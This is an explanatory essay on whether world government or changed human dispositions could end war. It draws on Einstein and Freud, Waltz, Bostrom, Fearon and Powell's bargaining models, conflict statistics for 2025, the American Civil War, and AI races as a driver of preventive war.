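# Could world government or a change in human dispositions bring lasting peace?

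## What are the two routes, and why does powerful technology raise the question?

World government and the reform of human dispositions are two old proposals for ending war. A world government would stand above all states, judge their disputes and enforce its judgments, so that no state would need to fight for its rights or its safety. Dante argued for one in the early fourteenth century. He reasoned that when two rulers of equal rank quarrel, someone with authority over both must decide (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *World Government*, 2006). Reforming dispositions would instead make people less ready to hate, fear or dominate one another, so that fewer would start wars or follow leaders who did. Advocates of this reform have looked to religion and schooling and, more recently, to drugs and genetic selection. Both proposals tend to come back when new weapons make war more dangerous.

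### Einstein's question and Freud's answer

Both ideas appear in Albert Einstein and Sigmund Freud's *Why War?* (1932), an exchange of letters. The League of Nations, founded after the First World War to keep the peace, had invited Einstein to discuss any problem he liked with anyone he liked. He chose to discuss war with Freud, the founder of psychoanalysis.

Einstein began with the institutional side, which he thought was simple in principle. States should agree to set up a body that legislates and judges, bring every dispute to it, accept its rulings and carry out its orders. But a court too weak to enforce its verdicts bends to outside pressure, so every nation would have to give up part of its sovereignty. A decade of efforts toward this had failed, and Einstein inferred that the obstacle was psychological. He blamed the ruling class's appetite for power and the few in each country who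 profit from arms, but that did not explain why so many others followed them with enthusiasm. He concluded that people have a lust for hatred and destruction that is dormant in normal times and easy to rouse. So he asked Freud whether anyone could guide people's mental development so that they resist it. He meant educated people too, since in his experience intellectuals gave way most readily.

Freud agreed that the court must exist and have force of its own. The League had met only the first requirement. Freud's account of how law arises explains why he thought force was not enough. In that account, many weak people can combine to overpower one strong man, and law is the combined strength of the group. If the group dissolves once it has beaten him, the next strong man starts the cycle again. The group therefore has to last, and it becomes strong when its members come to feel they belong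 together. Freud concluded that compulsion and ties of sentiment both hold a community together, and allowed that one may be enough where the other fails.

His historical cases give little reason to expect lasting peace from either force or shared sentiment alone. Roman conquest brought peace to the Mediterranean and the French kings' wars left a united France, so force can enlarge the area within which people live in peace. But most conquests fell apart because only violence held them together. The Greeks' sense of being one people made them fight each other less brutally, but it did not stop Greek cities from siding with Persia against a Greek rival.

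The second half of Freud's letter is about how far people can change. He traced human action to two kinds of instinct, one that preserves and unites and one that destroys, and thought the two were almost always mixed. He saw no likelihood of suppressing the destructive kind and thought it could at best be diverted from war. He proposed doing this indirectly, through whatever builds affection between people or makes them identify with one another, and through a class of independent thinkers who would guide the rest. His ideal was a community whose members all governed their instincts by reason, but he called the hope of one utopian. He considered the other methods more feasible but slow, and compared them to mills that grind so slowly that people starve before they get the flour.

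Yet Freud ended his letter with cautious hope. He argued that over a very long time, culture had strengthened the intellect and turned aggression inward, until people like Einstein and himself could not bear war. That change, together with a justified dread of future wars, might end war in the near future. This forecast was wrong, since the Second World War began seven years later, but a slow process that had reached only some people could still have been under way. Freud measured nothing, and he admitted that his theory of the instincts might look like mythology. Two points in his letter are more useful because they do not depend on that theory. Dispositions change slowly and unevenly, and a central authority needs some of the fellow feeling that reforming dispositions is meant to produce.

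### Where the cause of war lies

In 1959 the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz gave the underlying disagreement its standard form. He sorted explanations of war into three "images", according to where they place the cause. In the first, the cause is human nature. People are selfish, aggressive or foolish, and the cure is better people. In the second, the cause is the kind of state. Nineteenth-century liberals, for instance, expected despotisms to make war and self-governing peoples to avoid it. In the third, the cause is the system of states. No authority stands above them, so each has to look after itself and be ready to use force.

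Waltz thought an adequate explanation needs all three, and he explained how they fit together by way of bank robbery. Weak policing does not make anyone want money. If policing weakens, however, more of the people who want money will rob banks. The lack of an authority above states is a cause of that permissive sort. It does not make one state attack another, but it leaves nothing to prevent the attack when leaders or governments have a motive. (Later theorists asked a further question, why two states that both lose by fighting so often fail to strike a bargain instead.)

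A change in dispositions may make war more likely if only some states become more peaceable. Waltz's example was the 1930s, when Hitler grew more belligerent as the Western democracies grew more inclined to peace. The other route, world government, follows from the third image. Waltz granted that an effective government over all states would end international war, but he thought this close to trivial, like the statement that perfect people would not fight. He judged world government unattainable in practice, and he feared that humanity might die in the attempt to unite, or unite and find life under the new government worse than death.

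J. David Singer, reviewing the book in 1960, disputed the weight it gave to the system. He argued that a system affects decisions only through the way leaders perceive it, so individual minds still matter.

### What the words mean

A world government is a single political authority over all of humanity that can make rules binding on states and enforce them. It may be federal and limited, or unitary. None has ever existed. In 1946, after the atomic bombings of Japan, Einstein described a world government that would settle conflicts between nations by judicial decision, under a constitution that governments and nations had approved. It alone would control offensive weapons. The legal scholar Richard Falk sets a somewhat higher minimum. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that a world government requires compulsory third-party settlement of all disputes under law,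 complete disarmament of states and regions, a global legislature backed by enforcement, and some form of central leadership.

Global governance is the looser arrangement the world already has, in which rules and bodies such as the United Nations coordinate states without standing above them. Anarchy, in the study of international relations, means that no authority stands above states. It does not mean disorder, since Canada and the United States live in anarchy just as India and Pakistan do. A disposition is a lasting tendency to feel or act in a certain way, whether inborn, part of someone's character or a settled attitude. One example is the revulsion against war that Freud said he and Einstein shared.

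The term "singleton" is broader than "world government". The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, used it for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over major matters such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful machine could be a singleton. A world government on Earth would not be one if there were independent space colonies within its reach.

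Bostrom also counts a moral code as a possible singleton, provided that it spreads everywhere, prescribes enough to coordinate behaviour and rewards its followers for enforcing it on everyone else. On this definition, the two routes can lead to the same result. If people shared enough values and enforced them well enough on one another, this would coordinate behaviour as a government does, without anyone having set one up.

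### What technology changes

The seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes held that individuals need a sovereign over them to be safe, yet he did not think that states needed one. States protect the livelihoods of their subjects even while they threaten each other, so a world of many governments is much less miserable than a world with none. In the 1990s the political theorist Daniel Deudney argued that weapons had removed this difference. Once an enemy can destroy a whole country, its government is as exposed as Hobbes's lone individual, and it has the same reason to want a common power above it. (Deudney has since called a top-down world state impractical, and he favours a system of mutual restraints.)

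Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), turned this into a general argument about invention. He compares research to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons were grey, because a bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and few organisations can produce either. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a sheet of glass, some metal and a battery had been enough. He thinks humanity was lucky, because nobody chose the physics that made bombs hard to build.

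His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point reach capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. Devastation means at least the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, which today would be roughly 1.2 billion people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The default condition is the present order, and it has three features:

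- Preventive policing is limited. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to stop every individual or small group from doing what more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
- Global governance is limited. No dependable mechanism solves coordination problems between states, especially where vital security interests are at stake.
- Motives vary widely. Many people and states act largely from self-interest, and a few actors, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

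World government would remove the weakness of global governance, while a change in dispositions would alter the range of human motives. Neither would directly provide policing of individuals, though a world government could compel reluctant states to provide it.

How much each route would help depends on the kind of danger, and Bostrom distinguishes four.

| Type | How devastation comes about | Bostrom's illustration |
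|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual is enough to cause it | "Easy nukes": bombs from glass, metal and a battery |
| 2a | A few powerful actors have an incentive to use a devastating capability | "Safe first strike": whoever attacks first survives |
| 2b | A great many actors each gain by doing slight damage, and the damage adds up | "Worse global warming": a rise of 15°C or 20°C |
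| 0 | A technology carries a hidden risk, and even well-coordinated users go ahead with it | "Surprising strangelets": a physics experiment destroys the planet |

A technology is transformative for war if it changes who can cause mass destruction or who stands to gain from it. One example would be technology that made a nuclear first strike safe for the attacker. From the mid-1960s both superpowers could count on hitting back after an attack, partly because their missile submarines were hard to find. If submarines had been easy to track and launches hard to detect, fear alone would have given each side a reason to attack first. Another example would be a discovery that let five semi-skilled people spend a year making a biological agent that kills billions from a single release. This is a Type 1 danger, and Bostrom thinks civilisation under the default condition would probably last no more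 than a few years after such a discovery.

He also lists artificial intelligence among the possible sources of a safe first strike. Suppose one state came close to building artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work people do, and expected a lead large enough to keep every rival from catching up. Rivals who saw this coming would have a motive to strike or sabotage first, and the leader would have a motive to hurry, even if none of them had wanted a war.

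Either route could help prevent first strikes. An effective world government could ban the weapon and inspect for it, or keep its own arsenal for use against cheats. Gentler dispositions would also help, because only a handful of states would have to acquire them. Bostrom remarks that the scenario would be far less alarming between countries that regarded each other as Finland and Sweden do. Changing dispositions would do much less to stop the five people in the laboratory, because the reform would fail if it missed even one such group. Neither route prevents a Type 0 accident, in which everyone mistakenly agrees to proceed.

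All this depends on the hypothesis, which Bostrom regards as an open question, though he thinks nobody could reasonably be confident that it is false. He says almost nothing about the drawbacks of the powers that would guard against the danger. The Cold War gives little support to sceptics who reply that governments will act once a danger is plain. Both superpowers accepted for decades that nuclear war could destroy them, yet they managed only limited disarmament. Perhaps the risk was too small to force a solution, but a larger one might leave less time to negotiate.

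### What "lasting" demands

Lasting peace is much harder to achieve than peace for a generation. Suppose the chance of a catastrophic war is 1 per cent every year, independently of earlier years. The chance of avoiding one for *n* years is then 0.99 to the power *n*, which is about 37 per cent for a century. If the yearly risk is 0.1 per cent, the chance is about 90 per cent for a century but only about 37 per cent for a thousand years. These risks are illustrations and not estimates, but with any constant risk above zero, the chance of unbroken peace approaches zero over time.

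So the yearly risk has to keep falling, and it has to fall fast enough. If it is 1 in 101 in the first year, 1 in 102 in the second, and so on, the chance of unbroken peace is 50 per cent after a century and 10 per cent after nine hundred years, and it keeps falling towards zero. If the risk instead starts at 1 per cent and shrinks at a constant rate, halving every fifty years, the yearly risks add up to a finite sum, and the chance that the war never comes levels off at about 48 per cent.

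A world government would lower the risk only while it held together, and most of the empires in Freud's letter broke up. Bostrom thinks that surveillance and other security technologies might make a singleton permanently stable, but the same technologies would protect a bad one. Peaceable dispositions have to take hold again in every generation, and new inventions can raise the yearly risk again.

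## Why do wars happen, and what would each route have to change?

Waltz's permissive cause, the lack of an authority above states, does not explain why states choose to fight. Even the winner of a war would have been better off gaining the same territory without the deaths and ruined cities, and the loser would have been better off handing it over without a fight. The central puzzle for the American political scientist James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, is why two sides that know they will both lose something by fighting do not agree on a settlement that leaves each better off. Each answer to that question is a problem that a world government or a change in dispositions would have to fix.

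### The settlements that beat war

Suppose that states A and B dispute a prize, such as a territory, worth 1 in total. If they fight, A wins everything with probability *p* and B wins everything with probability 1 − *p*. War also causes losses of *a* for A and *b* for B, both measured as shares of the prize. A can expect *p* − *a* from war, so it prefers any split that gives it more than that. B can expect 1 − *p* − *b*, so it prefers any split that gives A less than *p* + *b*. Any split that gives A between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b* is therefore better than war for both. These splits form the bargaining range, and its width is *a* + *b*, the total losses from the war.

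In Fearon's example, two players have to divide $100, and each would pay $20 to fight for an even chance of taking it all. Fighting is worth $30 to each of them, so both would prefer any split that gives each player between $30 and $70. If one player's chance of winning were 80 per cent, the range for that player would be $60 to $100, which is just as wide. Inequality alone therefore does not rule out a deal, though a weak state gets a worse one than a strong state.

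The costs in the model include more than physical damage, since they measure how much a state minds fighting relative to what it hopes to win. Revulsion against killing raises these costs and widens the range, while a taste for glory has the opposite effect. A change in dispositions would work mainly by changing these costs.

### Secrets and bluffs

Two sides can fail to agree on a deal within the range if they disagree about who would win. If both players in the $100 example felt sure of victory, each would value war at $80 and refuse anything less. Fearon argues that rational leaders with the same information should arrive at the same estimate, so they must disagree because one side knows something the other does not. Both would gain by sharing what they know, but a state can often get a better deal by exaggerating its strength or its willingness to fight.

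The German government faced this difficulty in July 1914, when it was backing Austria against Serbia. The Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was sincere, but Russia would have issued the same warning if it had meant to back down. It changed few minds in Berlin, where the foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering" from St Petersburg.

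In 1904, Japan could not show Russia how strong it was. Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. He had excellent intelligence on Russian forces and knew how much a decade of reform had improved his own army. Most historians think Japan would have accepted a compromise. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japan's claims about its strength, and explaining the war plan would have helped them counter it.

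Uncertainty of this kind can make a risky demand rational. Suppose that each side has an even chance of winning a prize of 100 and that war would cost A 10. A thinks it equally likely that war would cost B 5 or 30. If A demands 55, B accepts in either case, because war would be worth at most 45 to it. If A demands 80, B accepts when its cost is 30 and fights when its cost is 5. The higher demand is worth 60 to A on average (half of 80 plus half of the 40 that A can expect from war), which is more than 55, so A makes it and accepts a 50% chance of war. B cannot prevent this by announcing that its cost is low, because it would say the same if its cost were high. Mobilising its army would be more convincing, because mobilising is dangerous and a state that did not want to fight would hesitate to do it.

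Both routes would help here. In the example, A would settle for the safe demand if war cost it more than 20, so A would only need to become moderately more averse to violence. An authority's inspectors could give both sides the same figures on troops and weapons, but they couldn't measure how much a government is willing to suffer.

Secrets better explain why a war starts than why it lasts. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) cites Fearon's finding that 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years. After a few years of fighting, each side usually knows what the other can do. Better information can even make war more likely. In the late 1930s the British government was unsure what Hitler wanted, and it became more willing to fight as it found out.

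### Prizes that cannot be divided

Some disputes seem to allow no compromise. France and Prussia went to war in 1870 after a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne, which only one prince could hold. Fearon accepted this as a possible cause of war but doubted that it was common, because states can pay each other or trade one issue against another. Princes used to buy and sell land, and in 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid fighting over it. States could also draw lots, as Mafia families have done to share out building contracts.

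Powell used the idea of a lottery to show that the difficulty in settling a dispute over an indivisible prize is enforcing the settlement. War over such a prize is itself a lottery. If A would win with a probability of 60 per cent, the two sides could draw lots at the same odds and avoid the destruction of a war. Both should prefer this, even if their leaders enjoy a gamble. But the loser of the draw would still have an army and could refuse to hand over the prize. Powell compares the lottery to arbitration in a commercial dispute, which saves the cost of a trial only if the loser cannot go to court anyway. Deciding who gets an indivisible prize is therefore easy, and a world court would be useful only if it could enforce the decision.

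### Promises that nobody can enforce

The same lack of enforcement can cause a war when power is shifting between states, even if the prize is easy to divide and the states have no secrets from each other.

Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 100. A has a 70 per cent chance of winning a war today but will have only a 30 per cent chance tomorrow. War on either day costs each side *c*. Only what each side holds from tomorrow onwards matters, because B can reopen today's agreement once it is stronger.

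If A and B are still at peace tomorrow, war will then be worth 30 − *c* to A and 70 − *c* to B. Avoiding war would leave them 2*c* more to divide. If they split that evenly, A gets 30 and B gets 70 in total. A can expect 30 from waiting and 70 − *c* from fighting now, so it fights whenever *c* is below 40.

| Cost of war to each side (*c*) | A expects from fighting today | A expects from waiting | A would get from a guaranteed 70/30 split | Without a guarantee, A |
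|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 30 | 70 | fights |
| 30 | 40 | 30 | 70 | fights |
| 40 | 30 | 30 | 70 | is indifferent |
| 50 | 20 | 30 | 70 | waits |

When *c* is 10, war today is worth 60 to A and 20 to B. A guaranteed split of 70 for A and 30 for B would give each of them 10 more than war. Both would gladly agree to it if B could be held to the deal. But B could threaten war tomorrow and take 70, and both know this today. Fearon points out that A attacks because it dislikes the peace it would later have to accept, not because it expects B to attack.

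An authority that enforced the 70/30 split would prevent this war for any positive *c*. It would have to make cheating unprofitable for B, which would gain 40 by reopening the deal. If inspectors caught four out of five breaches and B kept its gains even when caught, the penalty would have to exceed 50. If they caught fewer, it would have to be larger still. A would also have to trust that the authority will still exist later and be willing to act against B when B is strong.

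A stronger aversion to violence works less well. If it raised *c* from 10 to 30, both sides would mind war three times as much, but A would still attack. War is avoided only if *c* exceeds 40, the size of the shift in power. If *c* differs between the two sides, the average has to exceed 40, because the side that minds war more gets a worse settlement tomorrow. An honest government in B might help, but A would have to be sure that it was honest and that B's next government would be too.

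Powell found that war is certain in cases like this whenever power shifts by more than the bargaining surplus, which is what the two sides together save by not fighting. In the example the shift is 40 and the surplus is 2*c*. Even if A were sure of getting the whole surplus tomorrow, it would have 30 + *c* and would still attack whenever *c* was below 20. Generous bargaining therefore lowers the aversion that peace requires, but not to zero.

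Fears of this kind were common in Europe before 1914. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's judgement that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. In 1914 German leaders worried that Russia's growing army would lead it to push harder in the Balkans, where it could threaten the survival of Austria-Hungary. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but nobody could have held it to the promise. Fearon thinks this problem made German leaders more willing to risk war but did not cause the war by itself, since they hoped at first that Russia would let Austria have its way.

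Concessions can also shift power when they involve something of military value. In 1939 Finland refused to give Stalin a few tiny islands near Leningrad, partly because it expected him to use them to press for more, and the Soviet Union invaded. Small concessions are safer than large ones. Powell calculated that if war destroys a share *d* of the prize, a concession makes war certain only if it raises the other side's chance of winning by at least *d*/(1 − *d*). If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, that threshold is 25 percentage points.

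States have sometimes limited shifts in power themselves. In the classical European balance of power, a state that gained territory often let its rivals make matching gains, which gave them less reason to attack it. This can substitute for enforcement only when the source of power is something a state can share or give up.

Peace can also fail because deterrence costs too much. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. If a state has to spend heavily on arms every year, a single war that removes the threat can seem less expensive. An authority that could verify disarmament would make that spending unnecessary, but a dislike of violence would not reduce it while the rival stayed armed.

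### Arming out of fear and striking first

The security dilemma can begin when one state buys missiles only to protect itself. Its neighbour cannot tell what the missiles are for and buys some too, so each state faces more weapons than before. Many writers have treated this spiral as a direct cause of war. Fearon objects that it explains an arms race but not why the states would fight, because two frightened states still have a reason to bargain. Arming leads to war when it hides a state's intentions or when it is about to change who would win. Making people gentler would not by itself stop the spiral, since neither state needs to want a war. The neighbour would also have to know that they had become gentler. Inspection and agreed limits on weapons would address the fear directly.

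The advantage of attacking first is more dangerous. Fearon compares the situation to one between two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than face a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise to leave him alone. They also cannot build trust over time, as trading partners do, because a man who has been shot cannot retaliate later.

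Suppose two states are dividing a prize worth 100. A state has a 65 per cent chance of winning all of it by attacking first and a 35 per cent chance if its rival does, and each side loses 10 by fighting. Each can expect 55 from attacking first, so each needs at least 55 to keep the peace. No split can give both that much. If each side lost 20 by fighting, each would need only 45, and any split from 45/55 to 55/45 would be stable. In general, no split is stable when the advantage of striking first (here 30 percentage points) is greater than the two sides' combined losses as a percentage of the prize.

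Powell interprets a first-strike advantage as a hidden shift in power. A state that keeps negotiating gives its rival the chance to strike first, so its position worsens even though neither side has built new weapons. Fearon doubts that this advantage has often been large enough to cause a war by itself. The European armies of July 1914 had been at peace for years with the same weapons. He thinks the advantage more often narrows the range of stable settlements, which makes a bluff or misjudgement more dangerous.

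### Why faster technology makes bargaining harder

In Powell's account, the dangerous shifts are both large and rapid. If A lost its 40 points over ten years, it would lose only about four by waiting a year to decide, and B could compensate it along the way while A was still strong enough to insist. If A loses all 40 in a year, B has little time to compensate it. Any technology that speeds up changes in military or economic power therefore makes preventive war more tempting.

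Artificial intelligence might do this to an unusual degree. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe how AI systems that improve AI research could produce better systems, which would improve the research further. Such an "intelligence explosion" might quickly take the leading state from AGI to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. This could give that state a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world.

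IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* examines the premise that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone had superintelligence, either because the Communist Party would lose power or because China would cease to be a great power. In the worked example, a shift that large might cut A's chance of winning from 50 per cent to almost nothing. A would then wait only if war cost each side nearly half the value of the prize. When the prize is a government's survival, few wars would cost that much, though a nuclear war might.

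AI would also add to the other problems. Rendall and colleagues note that governments can't count AI capability the way they count missiles, and that tests of it are imprecise, so two governments could disagree about who is ahead. A secret cyberattack could leave a state weaker than it knows. Fear of a first strike could also grow if AI seemed likely to find an enemy's submarines or build an impenetrable missile defence. Even if mistaken, that fear might make a government quick to attack in a crisis.

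Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a government would go to war over a computer programme. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and an attack on data centres might not stop the rival's work. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, so it is hard to imagine either attacking the other over something that looks harmless. But the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a visible intelligence explosion would look far from harmless. A race would also add to the tension over Taiwan, which produces much of the world's supply of advanced chips.

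Specialists disagree about how much power would shift. In an essay in Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. If he is right, the largest shift would not happen. Spies might also copy the leading state's advances before its lead became decisive. But states act on the shifts they expect, so even a false belief that a rival is about to become unbeatable can start a preventive war.

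The paper by Rendall and colleagues describes three dangers of a race to superintelligence: it may lead to war, a state that chooses to race may lose, and the racers may hurry so much that they lose control of the technology, in which case neither side gets what it raced for. The paper finds little public evidence that China is racing to superintelligence and warns that American talk of a race could push China into one, which would be the early stages of a security dilemma.

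The leading state might try to reassure its rivals. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines whether the United States could credibly promise not to exploit a decisive advantage over its adversaries. The paper finds this hard if they are very confident that the United States would gain such an advantage and want to use it. The same problem arises in the worked example, where B's promise is worthless because A knows exactly what B will want tomorrow. The paper finds better prospects if the adversaries are unsure, because modest reassurance might then keep their fear below the level at which they would attack. Advanced AI might also help enforce such promises, but it would have to do so before the feared shift in power.

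### Where the model falls short

So far A and B have each behaved like a single rational person who suffers all of a war's losses. Leaders often suffer much less, and a victory may keep them in office. Powell modelled this with two factions competing for power inside one state. Suppose the ruling faction takes 80 per cent of whatever the state has and leaves its rivals 20. It has a 50 per cent chance of staying in power if there is peace and a 90 per cent chance if the state wins a war. The state has a 60 per cent chance of winning, and war would destroy a tenth of a prize of 100. A single rational ruler would accept any settlement worth more than 54, but the faction needs about 80 to make up for the risk of losing office in peacetime. The enemy will concede at most 64, so the states fight, although each state as a whole would gain from peace.

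To change that calculation, an authority would have to punish the leaders themselves or stop war from helping them keep office. Enforcing a split between the two states would not change it. Gentler dispositions among the public could help if they made people unwilling to fight for a leader or to reward one for a victory. Einstein hoped for something close to this.

Leaders also misjudge their chances of winning. Fearon thought that ordinary limits on reasoning might cause more of the disagreement about military strength than secrets do. If secrets were the main cause, a leader who met unexpected resistance in a negotiation should conclude that the enemy was stronger than he had thought, but Fearon knew of no clear case of this in any international crisis. Inspectors can supply accurate figures, but a government convinced that its soldiers are braver may ignore them, so reducing nationalism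 might help more in such cases than providing better data.

The model is also more useful for identifying dangerous conditions than for predicting wars. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that chance decides which disputes end in fighting. If so, the conditions can't explain why a particular dispute led to war when others did not. Either route should therefore be judged by how much it lowers the odds of war, and a few peaceful decades would be weak evidence that it had lowered them.

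Hatred and affection affect the model more than a general dislike of violence does, because they change what each side wants for the other. Suppose, in the example of shifting power, that each side counts half of the other's losses as its own gains. A would then attack today unless war cost each side more than 120, which is more than the whole prize is worth. If instead each side counted half of the other's gains as its own, a cost of about 13 would keep the peace, compared with 40 when neither cares about the other. A would mind less about losing ground to B, and would also mind the harm that war did to B. Affection can therefore prevent a war that even a much stronger dislike of violence would not.

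Enforcement still works when the hatred is moderate, because both sides are better off with a guaranteed 70/30 split than with a war. But if each side values the other's loss as highly as its own gain, no split is better for both than war. The same is true if leaders enjoy fighting enough to make up for what they lose in war. An authority would then have no bargain to enforce, and could keep the peace only by threatening a punishment that outweighed what the sides expected to gain from war.

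## Would a world government actually prevent war?

In the worked examples, the authority that enforced a settlement was strong, impartial and sure to last. Few real governments are all three, so both advocates and critics of world government look for evidence in how well existing governments have kept the peace among their own people.

### The argument from life inside states

The traditional case for world government has four steps:

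1. Where no government could keep order, people had to defend themselves, and feuds and private wars were common.
2. Governments ended private war by monopolising force. They broke up private armies and made people take their quarrels to court.
3. States now stand to one another as those people once did.
4. A common power above states would therefore end war between them.

One argument for world government, the domestic analogy, is that individuals need to stand in awe of a common power to live in peace, so states must do the same. This definition comes from the Australian scholar Hedley Bull, who rejected the analogy, and is quoted in *Reflections on the Domestic Analogy*. World federalists have another argument, which they regard as airtight, according to Ranney's *World Peace through Law* (2009). If mediation cannot resolve a conflict, only war or law can, and the law has to be enforceable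 against individuals. But many conflicts are not resolved by either. North and South Korea have never settled theirs, and since 1953 an armistice backed by deterrence has kept them from returning to full-scale war.

The history in the second step is broadly right, but a ban and a court were not enough to end private war. In 1495 the Holy Roman Empire, which covered much of central Europe, outlawed feuds and set up a court to replace them. The Empire relied on its princes to enforce the court's judgments. Nobles went on feuding for decades, and from 1618 the princes and their foreign allies fought the Thirty Years' War, which killed millions, largely within the Empire's borders.

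Bull's main objection was to the third step. Hobbes had argued that all individuals are in danger because even the weakest can kill the strongest, for instance while he sleeps. A state can stay on guard at all times, and a single attack seldom destroys it. A large state may have almost nothing to fear from a small one. States are also more self-sufficient than individuals, since each can run a whole economy within its borders. States therefore need a common power less than individuals do, and Bull thought they could maintain considerable order without one through diplomacy, international law and the balance of power.

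Nuclear weapons have made states more vulnerable, as Deudney argued, but not quite as vulnerable as individuals in Hobbes's state of nature. A country with missiles on submarines can still retaliate after its cities are destroyed. This ability already gives it some protection, which it would have to give up to a world government.

The case for a common power does not depend on the analogy between states and people, because enforceable agreements would help even if the two were nothing alike. It is harder to say whether the enforcer could avoid wars of its own.

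### Civil war

If one government ruled the world, every war would be a civil war. This is the main objection to the claim that world government would bring peace. Waltz pointed out that the most destructive wars of the century after Napoleon's defeat took place within states. Some estimates put the death toll of China's Taiping Rebellion, which began in 1851, as high as 20 million.

The latest figures come from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), which counts a conflict once it has caused 25 battle deaths in a year. For 2025, Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) reports 65 conflicts involving at least one state, the most since the series began in 1946. Eight were between states, also a record and up from two in 2023. The other 57 were within states, according to WNYC's *Conflicts on rise globally, highest level since WWII, data shows*. *Conflict Trends* (Rustad, 2026) puts the battle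 deaths in all 65 at about 153,000.

UCDP's summary does not fully break down these deaths by type of conflict, but the Russia-Ukraine war alone accounted for at least 94,700. Subtracting that from the total gives an upper limit on deaths in conflicts within states.

| Organised violence in 2025 | Number | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts between states | 8 | at least 94,700 |
| Conflicts within states | 57 | at most about 58,300 |
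| Conflicts between non-state groups, such as drug cartels | 75 | about 14,500 |
| Attacks on civilians by governments or armed groups | 55 perpetrators | about 76,500 |

In 88 per cent of the conflicts involving states in 2025, the two sides were already under a single government, which supports critics of world government. Its defenders can point out that wars between states caused at least 62 per cent of the battle deaths in those conflicts. Preventing every conflict between states that year, with nothing else changed, would have saved at least 39 per cent of the roughly 244,600 people who died in organised violence, but up to 150,000 would still have died.

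The division between civil and international conflicts also depends on what counts as a state. Rustad lists Israel as having two civil conflicts and three international ones, and counts the war against Hamas in Gaza as civil because Hamas is not a state. Under a world government, every other war would also count as civil, but would be no less deadly.

The figures give some support to the idea that weak government is dangerous. Nineteen of the 35 countries with a conflict had more than one. Myanmar had five civil conflicts, and Afghanistan, Cameroon, Mali, Nigeria and Pakistan each had more than three conflicts. In most of these countries, the government has never controlled all of its territory or has lost control of part of it. In Sudan, a paramilitary force captured the city of El Fasher and massacred civilians, which largely explains the year's worldwide death toll from attacks on civilians.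 Governments were responsible for almost 5,900 of those deaths, or about 8 per cent.

This is weak evidence about causes, since it covers a single year and a long war can ruin a government that was once effective. Strong governments such as Stalin's have also killed millions of their own people, so the type of government seems to matter as well as its strength. *Political violence in democracies* cites research that credits democratic institutions with restraining civil war and large-scale repression, but argues that democracies were never quite as peaceful as they seemed.

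Whether a world government would prevent war depends heavily on which existing states it would resemble. In its first decades, it might have more in common with states still fighting for control than with the settled democracy its advocates tend to picture. It would begin with more languages, religions and rival armies than any country has today, and with little of the loyalty that established governments can draw on.

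### A union that ended in war

The United States before its Civil War is a useful test because its states had joined a common government without giving up all their military force. *The Philadelphian System* (Deudney 1995) treats the union of 1787 to 1861 as a third kind of order between anarchy and hierarchy, named after the city where delegates drafted the Constitution. The union had no monopoly of legitimate violence and the states kept their own militias, so it was not a full state. But the states had given up too much autonomy for it to be a system of independent states.

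Deudney uses the word "negarchy" for this structure, in which each part has enough power to stop the others from dominating it. The founders feared both war between the states and a central government strong enough to oppress them. They had already seen the danger of too little central power in 1786, when indebted farmers in Massachusetts rebelled and the state's militia refused to suppress them. This won support for a stronger union.

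The federal government kept the peace between the American states for about seventy years after the Constitution took effect. That peace ended in the Civil War, in which roughly 620,000 to 750,000 soldiers died, about 2 per cent of the population. The same share of today's world population would be over 160 million people.

The peace had depended on a balance between slave states and free states. Every state had an equal vote in the Senate, so Congress often admitted new states in pairs, one slave and one free, to keep either side from outvoting the other. Then Minnesota and Oregon joined as free states in 1858 and 1859. Deudney notes that the South's position now seemed beyond recovery unless the country expanded into the Caribbean.

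This was a commitment problem inside a union. Southern leaders feared what a free-state majority would eventually do about slavery, and no promise could bind that majority permanently. Early in 1861 Congress approved a constitutional amendment to protect slavery where it existed, but the seceded states did not return. A union can therefore stop its members from fighting over territory and still leave them with reason to fight over who controls the union. The compromises that had kept the peace also preserved slavery, so that peace excluded the enslaved, who numbered about four million by 1860.

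One lesson is that the union was too weak. Its members disagreed about whether the states had kept their sovereignty, and the states that seceded had militias they could use to start a war. The Center for the Study of Federalism's *Civil War* describes how the federal government organised state militia units into a huge national army, and how the North's victory made the union permanent. No state has tried to leave by force since. But the war produced this stronger government. If the founders had proposed it in 1787, some states might have refused to join, and those that joined would have had even more reason to fear losing control of it.

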